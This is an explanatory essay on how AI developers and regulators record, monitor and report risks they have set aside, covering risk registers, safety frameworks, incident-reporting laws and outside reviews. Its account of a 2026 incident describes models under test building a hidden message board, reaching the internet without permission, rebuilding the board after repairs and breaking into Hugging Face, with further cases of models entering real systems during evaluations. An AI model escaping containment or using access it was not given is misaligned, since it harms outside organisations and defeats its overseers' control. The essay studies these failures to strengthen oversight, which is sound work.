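The reason for setting a risk aside matters because it determines when the developer should reconsider. A developer that set a risk aside for lack of a test should reconsider when somebody publishes one. If it thought its models were too weak to cause the harm, it should reconsider when their abilities jump. The owner is a named person, so that an employee who notices something odd knows whom to tell. An indicator is something observable that would probably change if the risk were growing, and a trigger is the result that forces a new decision. The review date is meant to catch changes that the indicator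 misses.

An imaginary developer might have written this entry for autonomous replication in January 2026:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A model copies itself or acquires computing power outside the company's control, and people cannot easily shut it down |
| Current decision | Research only; cannot by itself delay a release |
| Owner | The head of model evaluations, by name, with a named deputy |
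| Reason | Nobody can yet convert test scores into a probability of severe harm. The company has not found the risk to be low |
| Evidence | Tests published in 2025 suggest that models are getting close to some of the necessary abilities. No known case outside a test |
| Probability | No useful estimate |
| Indicators | The share of replication tasks each major model completes; any case of a model getting internet access, passwords or computing power that nobody gave it |
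| Triggers | A model completes half of the tasks, or staff confirm one case of unauthorised access |
| Response | The owner stops the activity that day. The safety committee decides within ten working days whether to track the risk |
| Safeguards meanwhile | Isolated test environments and monitoring of all agents under test |
| Disagreement | One reviewer would track the risk now, because a mistake could be impossible to reverse |
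| Next review | April 1, 2026. If nobody completes the review, the company treats the risk as tracked until somebody does |

The entry works without a probability because the developer can observe both indicators directly. The 50% trigger is arbitrary, and another developer might choose 30%. The trigger is useful mainly because the developer chose it before seeing the results.

The rule about missed reviews is probably the most important line, since the easiest way to forget a risk is to keep postponing its review. The rule makes the next release harder, instead of easier, when a team postpones. A busy team could still hold a five-minute review and change only the date. Recording disagreement makes that a little more awkward, because somebody has to answer the reviewer's objection each time.

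### NIST's advice on unmeasured risks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. *Measure*, part of the accompanying playbook, advises organisations to measure the most significant risks first and to document any risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured".

A good record would state whether a company cannot fully test for a risk or could test for it but has assigned nobody to do so. For example, OpenAI cannot fully test for nuclear weapons risks without classified information, while a company might be able to test for autonomous replication but have nobody working on it. Recording both risks as "not measured" would hide this difference.

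After documenting the gap, organisations should consider ways to track risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques or have no metrics yet, according to myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.2*, an unofficial copy of NIST's text. They can develop new measurements as part of their regular monitoring. A neighbouring item, also copied by myctrl.tools, calls for "approaches, personnel, and documentation" to identify and track existing, unanticipated and emerging risks.

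This is sensible advice, and the mention of personnel supports giving each risk an owner. But an organisation could say it had "considered" tracking a risk and then do nothing, so a developer still has to add its own triggers and dates. NIST is updating the framework, so the wording may change.

### A separate register for slow risks

A register built around incidents works badly for slow harms, because there may never be an incident that prompts a review. The UK government deals with this by keeping two lists. Its National Risk Register covers acute emergencies, such as floods and terrorist attacks. Its Chronic Risks Analysis, published in July 2025, covers 26 longer-term problems, such as antimicrobial resistance, that gradually weaken the economy, society or national security.

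AI developers could do the same for harms such as emotional reliance on chatbots. The entry's indicator would need to be a trend rather than a single event. For example, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. A trigger might be that share rising to 0.225% and staying at least that high for two quarters. If the number of users stayed the same, that rise would mean another 600,000 people.

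Executives may treat a second list as less important, reading the register of emergencies every month and the register of slow risks once a year. Somebody also has to read the two lists together, because slow risks can make emergencies worse. Antimicrobial resistance, for example, leaves doctors with fewer drugs during an epidemic.

### Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels

The lower levels that Google DeepMind added to its framework in April 2026, called Tracked Capability Levels, are a more formal way to watch a risk. They apply in only two areas:

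- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** A model reaches the level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that could do significant, but not severe, harm.
- **Stealth and situational awareness.** A model reaches the level if it understands its circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

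The new Tracked Capability Levels mark smaller dangers that need managing in their own right. They are easy to confuse with the framework's alert thresholds, which only warn that a critical level may be near.

| | Alert threshold | Tracked Capability Level | Critical capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it marks | A critical level may be near | Risk of significant harm | Risk of severe harm |
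| What follows | Further analysis and a response plan | Proportionate safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk | Safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk and a safety case |
| Can it hold up a release? | Not by itself | Yes | Yes |

A safety case is a structured, checkable argument that the developer has reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind requires one only at critical levels. It also recommends a specific level of security against theft for each critical level, but not for tracked levels. Even so, the company cannot publicly release a model that reaches a tracked level until an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. Tracked levels are therefore stronger than an early threshold that only starts an investigation.

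Once a model reaches the stealth level, Google DeepMind will also periodically reassess the danger from misalignment, including from high-risk uses inside the company. If that danger is unacceptable, the company will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

In a review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI welcomed the tracked levels as an earlier layer of risk management, but found the stealth definition vague and could not tell which tests Google DeepMind would use to apply it. The weapons definition depends on a distinction between "significant" and "severe" harm that the company does not explain. The reviewer also wanted to know who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree.

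For cyberattack and manipulation, Google DeepMind still relies on alert thresholds for early warning.

### OpenAI's promise of periodic review

OpenAI handles its Research Categories more loosely. Compared with the fields of a good register entry, the two companies' public commitments look like this:

| | OpenAI's Research Categories | Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The Safety Advisory Group receives reviews; no named person | An "appropriate governance function"; no named person |
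| Indicator | Latest research and findings | Early warning evaluations |
| Trigger | "Sufficient evidence" | Reaching a described level of ability |
| Response | A possible response for each category | Safeguards and a decision on the remaining risk |
| Review | "Periodically" | The whole framework at least once a year |

OpenAI wrote down what it might do about each risk. For autonomous replication, it could make the risk a Tracked Category, but it gave no specific trigger for doing so.

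A yearly review can be too slow when models change quickly. A warning that arrives at a random time would wait an average of six months for an annual meeting, compared with six weeks for a quarterly one. Google DeepMind promises an earlier review if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate, but this helps only if the people who decide learn of the problem.

### The Hugging Face incident

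The events of summer 2026 show how such news can fail to arrive. The models that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to stay in an isolated environment while OpenAI tested their hacking skills. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

OpenAI had already considered the general danger. The abilities most relevant to the incident, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, had been Research Categories for more than a year. Staff saw the first warning signs in the same month that the company published its Frontier Governance Framework, which listed loss of control as a risk.

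The table combines the chronology in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with details of the June alert from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and decide that the evaluation need not stop |
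| July 5 | After an outage, the security team opens an incident, makes repairs and lets the evaluations resume |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own models |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that it was responsible |

According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, wanting to know whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

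July 5 may be the most revealing moment, because by then OpenAI had most of the information it needed but no single person had all of it. At least one team had seen the message board, and on-call staff had investigated an alert about it. Yet the leaders of the July 5 response did not know that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault and repaired it.

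### Why nobody was monitoring the tests

OpenAI already had systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these evaluations. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an anonymous employee who said that evaluations ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default.

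Both explanations could be true. OpenAI wrote in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest. The gap therefore resulted from setting priorities, and the company had ranked internal tests too low.

Pachocki's explanation also points to a circular problem. A capability evaluation is meant to find out what a model can do, so a developer that chooses the test's safeguards by guessing the result will be least protected when the guess is too low. It would be safer to assume that the model can do whatever the test is designed to detect. For example, the safeguards for a test of whether a model can break into computers should be strong enough to contain a model that can.

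Putting autonomy on the list of tracked risks might not have closed this gap. Cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category, and the models escaped during a test of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's main checks applied before a model's release, and this research model was never going to be released. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, arguing in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

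### What better tracking could have changed

Suppose OpenAI had used the imaginary entry above. The late-May sighting would have met the trigger for unauthorised access, and the owner would have had to stop the tests about six weeks before the break-in. In June, two weeks before the break-in, the on-call staff would have had a rule to follow instead of having to rely on their own judgement. On July 5, the response leaders could have looked up the earlier reports.

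Stopping the tests matters more here than noticing the problem. OpenAI responded on July 5, and its repairs cleared the message board. By July 8, the agents had built a new one and were back on the internet. An earlier response of the same kind might only have delayed the break-in by a few days. Someone would probably have had to recognise that the models' behaviour was the problem, and keep the tests closed until they had dealt with it, to prevent the break-in.

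Monitoring could also have helped. OpenAI calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That would have been later than the May sighting, but early enough if the team had acted at once.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote "should have". "Should have" seems right for the late-May sighting, because models under test had reached the internet without permission, and a developer needs no special foresight to adopt a rule against ignoring that.

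### What hindsight adds

A good trigger is much easier to write after the event. The imaginary entry is dated January 2026, but its trigger for unauthorised access fits the incident so closely that it may reflect hindsight. A real team writing then might have watched only replication scores, which might not have changed in time. Still, OpenAI had warned in 2025 about models that could get around their isolation, so a team could have chosen this indicator without knowing what would happen.

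The calculation about monitoring has the same weakness. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour in the incident, so they should do well on that incident. A fairer test would be to fix the monitor's settings, run it on records the investigators had not studied, and count both the dangerous runs it caught and the harmless ones it flagged.

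Hindsight also makes it easy to overlook the other alerts. The employee who spoke to Booth said that models had broken out of isolated environments before and that the company always tried to patch the holes. If dozens of such escapes had ended harmlessly, the staff on call in June had some reason to expect that this one would too.

It is natural but dangerous to dismiss a risk because it has not yet caused harm. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen damage to its booster seals on earlier flights, all of which had landed safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people come to accept a warning sign because nothing bad has followed it yet.

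A rough calculation shows why a string of harmless alerts is a poor reason to carry on. Suppose that one alert in 50 comes before a serious break-in, that stopping the test prevents it, and that each stop costs $100,000 in idle machines and staff time. If a break-in does $20 million of damage, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of one is above 0.5%:

$100,000 ÷ $20,000,000 = 0.005

The actual chance in this example is 2%, so staff should stop every time, even though 49 of the 50 stops will turn out to be unnecessary. These figures are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff received. But if a manager judged each stop by its outcome, staff would soon learn not to stop.

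### Getting a weak signal to someone who can act

OpenAI has since tried to make escalation less dependent on individual judgement. It is clarifying when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe automated alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default in June, when the evaluation continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it.

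On September 16, OpenAI added a process for cases of misalignment. Any employee can flag one for review by the safety and alignment teams, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported. The teams put it on one of these tracks:

- ready for disclosure, with a public report within six business days;
- minor investigation, with a report within 12 business days;
- larger investigation, for complex cases that often involve other organisations, with a longer timetable.

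OpenAI employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if others overrule them. The company also favours disclosure when it is unsure whether an incident matters, which is the right default for weak signals.

With this process, the team would have had somewhere to send its observation in late May. But the deadlines are for publishing a report, so a dangerous test could keep running for 12 business days while someone writes one. The 30-minute rule fills part of that gap, but it applies to automated alerts. Extending it to credible reports from employees would be simple.

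The six cases that OpenAI published with the new process suggest how long weak signals can go unnoticed. According to Fried and Sabin, the earliest happened in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company observed in the previous six months. If both accounts are correct, OpenAI took more than four months to notice at least one of them.

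### What more tracking costs

Maintaining the register costs little. A company that spends one person-day per quarter reviewing each of 20 entries needs 80 person-days a year, or roughly a third of one employee's time. Gathering new evidence costs far more (the biology trial cost $1.9 million), so a developer should pay for it mainly where the result could change a decision.

Monitoring takes more resources. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% overhead, though this varies a lot between workloads. The overhead would be a fifth of the company's computing power, as Constantin described it, only if the company monitored everything. If the monitored work used 30% of its computing power, the overhead would be 6% of the total.

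False alarms take up people's time as well as computing power. Imagine a monitor that checks 100,000 agent runs a month, of which ten are dangerous. It catches nine of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs:

| | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| With a second check that clears 90% of false alerts | 9 | About 100 | 8% |

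If two people spent half an hour on each alert, the single monitor would take about 1,000 staff hours a month, the work of six full-time employees. They would find something real less than once in a hundred alerts, and would probably stop looking very hard. The second check would cut the work to about 110 hours, assuming it never dismisses a real alert.

OpenAI's new system uses this kind of design. Simple detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and need more computing power. Staff receive top-priority alerts only for likely violations of important security boundaries.

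The 30-minute rule has another drawback, because an alert that nobody can explain stops the work. If staff cleared nine-tenths of the false alerts in the example in time, the company would still have about ten unnecessary pauses a month. That may be acceptable given how quickly the rule allows a company to respond. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a problem, so the whole process should take about an hour. In July, much of the intrusion at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

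Companies may also worry about the legal consequences of keeping good records. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and 15 states had earlier told it to preserve its documents. A register entry showing that a company knew of a danger and decided not to act could hurt it in court. Lawyers may therefore prefer vague entries, or none, which would defeat the register's purpose. But a careful entry can also help a company by showing that it had a reason for not acting, watched for changes and responded to them. Whether that is enough to encourage honest records depends partly on how regulators and courts treat companies that keep them.

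## What developers must report

California and the European Union both require developers to disclose how they handle severe risks, but they differ on which risks count. California's SB 53 has a closed definition of "catastrophic risk", so the law doesn't require developers to assess risks outside that definition. The EU's rules name four risks and also require developers to look for others. This duty could reveal risks that a developer has set aside, but only if the developer judges them serious enough to count.

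### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on them. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so a manipulated election could qualify.

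Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyber offence;
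- harmful manipulation.

To find other systemic risks, a developer first lists risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, using what it knows about its own and similar models, including past incidents and near misses. It then considers features of each risk, such as how quickly the harm would spread, whether people could reverse it, and whether a few people could cause it. Finally, it decides which risks are systemic.

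Under the Code, speed and irreversibility count towards treating a risk as systemic, but a risk can qualify without either. OpenAI's fifth criterion requires at least one of them, so the Code's approach suits slow harms better. However, the developer makes the final decision, and a thorough search can still end with the same four risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists only those four.

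The Code also sets rules for when a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, a developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. If tiers do not suit a risk, the developer can use other criteria, but the four named risks must have tiers. OpenAI's "exploratory" approach to manipulation, which has no tiers, is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

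### The dispute over optional risks

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third draft, in March 2025, kept the four risks above as compulsory and moved discrimination and several others to a list for developers to consider. Some of the legislators who had negotiated the Act protested that a voluntary code was narrowing the law, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and society.

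The drafters also had a reasonable argument that discrimination is often not specific to the most advanced models, since a simple hiring program can discriminate against thousands of applicants. Discrimination also depends heavily on how an employer uses the program, which the developer of the underlying model may never see. But this argument applies to particular cases of discrimination, and doesn't rule out that an advanced model could create a systemic risk to fundamental rights.

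The final text of the Code is a compromise. Developers have to consider risks to fundamental rights and society when they search for systemic risks, but they do not have to conclude that any of them is systemic. The Code therefore leaves the dispute over whether these risks are systemic to each company's private assessment, which outsiders cannot easily follow.

### What the laws require in December 2026

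| | EU (AI Act and Code) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Four named risks and any others the developer identifies | A closed definition | Almost the same definition as California's |
| Main documents | A safety framework and a report on each model, sent to the EU's AI Office | A public safety framework and a public report on each new model | A public safety framework and reports much like California's |
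| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
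| Status | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The documents the EU requires go mostly to the regulator, and a developer has to publish summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires developers to publish more. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, and must follow it. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. Summaries of the risks from models used inside the company go only to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

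California requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks now matters legally. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with High cyber capability, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is one of OpenAI's Research Categories, which it does not track, so the dispute was partly about whether an untracked risk could affect a release.

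A developer can avoid such disputes by promising less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a debate in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right, since Anthropic can be more ambitious in a voluntary policy that no attorney general can enforce, but its strongest promises to the public are then the easiest to break.

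California's incident rules mostly apply after someone has been injured or killed. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify, because it injured nobody and happened during a test designed to provoke hacking, though not hacking of Hugging Face.

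The 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so it does little about delays in discovery. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic found three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, and the company found it only seven months later, in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

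### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports go further than any of these laws in asking a company to explain its overall judgement. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and the internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already reported on. Each report has to include:

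- the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess;
- the evidence on each model's abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place;
- the absolute risk that remains after those safeguards, for each threat;
- an overall assessment of the risk, and whether the benefits justify it;
- changes in safeguards since the last report, and any goals the company missed.

When a developer deprioritises a risk, the most relevant item it reports is its criteria for choosing risks, because outsiders can dispute them. But Anthropic does not promise to list the risks it rejected. Without that list, readers cannot check whether the company applied its criteria consistently.

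Anthropic can redact material for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons. It discloses that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief justification. Anthropic must seek a full outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the overall risk. That condition had little effect on the first two reports, but it matters now because Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold. Its next report is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic's leaders, board or trust decide whether redactions would have that effect, although more than 200 employees will see the full text and can object.

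The August 2026 report contained an unusual correction. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explained that Anthropic had not run its biological weapons filters for 11 months on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so nobody was likely to notice misuse. Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

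The February report rated the risk "very low" without considering these platforms. Anthropic now rates the February risk as "low" and thinks other such problems are more likely to exist. This is a strong argument for repeated reports, since a single report would have left the error uncorrected. It also shows that a company can track a risk, spend a great deal on safeguards and still leave out a large group of users.

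### METR's review of the August report

On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review of the August report's section on misaligned models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

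Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for a low rating affects how long it will last. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 20% chance that a capable model would try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail:

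0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 5%, even though its alignment and the safeguards are no worse. A low rating that depends on limited capabilities therefore needs checking with every major model. Anthropic has released several major models since July.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions had therefore made the company look safer on this point, whether or not Anthropic intended that. Readers of the public report could not have corrected for this, because they could not tell from a redaction whether the missing text was reassuring.

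METR reached similar conclusions about other parts of Anthropic's reports. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the models covered in February had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The staff survey that Anthropic relied on was small, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". Later evidence from outside the report persuaded METR instead. In November, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

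In all three reviews, METR accepted the rating but had serious doubts about the evidence or the threshold. A public summary that gave only the rating would leave out those doubts.

### How much an outside reviewer can do

METR had much greater access to Anthropic's data for a separate study published the same day in November. But METR noted in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined on December 4 to provide the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

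The public therefore has to trust METR, and some critics don't. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

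METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's evidence suggests that it doesn't approve whatever it receives. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because it can publish a disagreement but cannot delay a release or force Anthropic to hand over a document. A regulator with those powers could use METR's technical work without depending on Anthropic's continued goodwill.

### Risks that none of these channels would reveal

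The table applies these rules to four risks that at least one developer has given lower priority.

| Risk | EU | California and New York | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with nuclear weapons | Regulator receives an assessment | Within the legal definition | Not among the threats Anthropic must cover |
| Political persuasion | Regulator receives an assessment | Outside the definition | Not required |
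| Emotional reliance on chatbots | Only if the developer calls it systemic, or after serious harm to a person | Outside the definition | Not required |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Only if the developer calls it systemic | Outside the definition | Not required |

Slow harms are the largest gap in the reporting requirements. An EU incident report might describe one chatbot user's death, but no company has to add up such harms over a year or compare them with the previous year's total. California's SB 243, a narrower law on companion chatbots, will require operators to report how often they referred users to crisis services, starting in July 2027. That count will be useful, but it won't measure how much harm occurred.

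The rules also do not cover harms to which several companies' models contribute, because each developer reports only on its own models. No rule requires a developer to tell the public which risks it considered and set aside, or why. An EU regulator might learn this from a confidential report if the developer carefully recorded its search for risks.

These gaps come partly from companies' own safety frameworks. Williams and Freund note that the frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Legislators who start with the companies' lists are likely to copy some of their omissions.

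### Learning from near misses

Aviation has a well-tested way of collecting warnings that fall outside accident reports. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain because the crew had misunderstood when they could descend. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

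The US aviation regulator responded with a confidential reporting system. Pilots distrusted it at first because the regulator could also punish them, so NASA has run it since 1976. NASA removes identifying details and publishes lessons from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

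AI developers with a common weakness could benefit in the same way. Suppose five companies use evaluation software with the same hidden flaw, and at each company it causes a near miss about once every ten months. A company working alone would wait ten months on average for its first warning, but if all five shared reports, the average wait would be two months. Anthropic's four incidents are a plausible case for sharing. One outside partner built all the evaluations involved, and the same kind of misconfiguration connected each of them to the internet, so any other developer using that partner would have wanted to know at once.

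Some features of aviation reporting do not carry over to AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so NASA can make a report anonymous, but a detailed account of an incident at one of four leading AI companies would be easy to trace. Pilots also tend to notice when they have nearly hit something, whereas Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to check that it had not missed other incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because a rise may only mean that more people are reporting.

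A confidential system would still help if employees could report directly and an independent body received the reports. California's Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymous yearly summaries of incident reports in 2027, but these will mostly cover events serious enough to meet the law's narrow definition. A near-miss system would need a much lower bar, such as any case in which a model crossed a boundary its developer believed was secure.

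### A first attempt across four companies

The closest thing so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR used this and public sources to gather 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour across companies. In a June progress report, METR (2026) plotted incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its user's intentions and how deceptive it was.

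METR used the evidence to assess whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. At the time, OpenAI treated autonomous replication as a research topic, so this risk could not by itself delay an OpenAI release.

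The exercise covered whole companies rather than single models, which helped METR examine models that might never be released. The companies could not veto the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, and all could redact or anonymise that information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The 44 incidents are therefore useful as examples of what can go wrong, but are a poor guide to which company has the most problems.

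### What a public entry should state

A public entry on a deprioritised risk can be much shorter than the internal register described in "Keeping track of a risk that has been set aside". It should let an outsider see what the company decided, why, and what would change its mind. An imaginary company might publish this one:

> **Emotional reliance on chatbots.** The company tests for this before major releases, but a poor result alone cannot delay a release. It set the risk aside because no single case meets its severity threshold. It has not estimated the total yearly harm. If the share of weekly users showing heightened attachment (0.15% at the last count) rises by half and stays there for two quarters, the company will reconsider whether to track the risk. Two of the seven reviewers disagreed with setting the risk aside. To protect participants' privacy, the company has withheld one study,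 which suggests a slightly higher risk than the published evidence does. The next review is in March 2027.

The sentence about the missing estimate keeps readers from taking "set aside" to mean "low". The sentence about the withheld study follows METR's practice of disclosing whether redacted information was important to its conclusions. Giving the direction as well would have helped readers of Anthropic's August report.

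### Objections to publishing

Publishing could help attackers. If an entry shows that a company has no good test for some kind of cyberattack, people might be more inclined to try it. This is a good reason to give the details of tests and filters only to a regulator, but a much weaker reason to conceal that the company has set a risk aside. It hardly applies to slow harms such as emotional reliance, where there may be no attacker.

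Legal exposure is probably the bigger obstacle. Lawyers who want vague internal records would worry even more about public ones, because California can fine a large developer for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Legislators could offer limited protection, like the protection pilots have, so that a prompt and honest entry could not by itself prove negligence. Courts should still be able to use the underlying facts. Otherwise, a company could protect itself from a lawsuit by publishing a damaging fact first.

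Readers can also miss important findings in longer reports. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages. The Next Web considered the missing biological filters the report's most serious disclosure, but most news coverage focused on the change in the misalignment rating. Few people would read all of a report that gave ten pages to each of the 24 kinds of risk in the survey by Saeri and colleagues.

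A strict length limit would help, and so would a first page listing only the entries that have changed since the last report. A company could still word an important change so blandly that readers miss it. An outside reviewer with access to the full register could check that page in a day or two and name anything that should have been on it.
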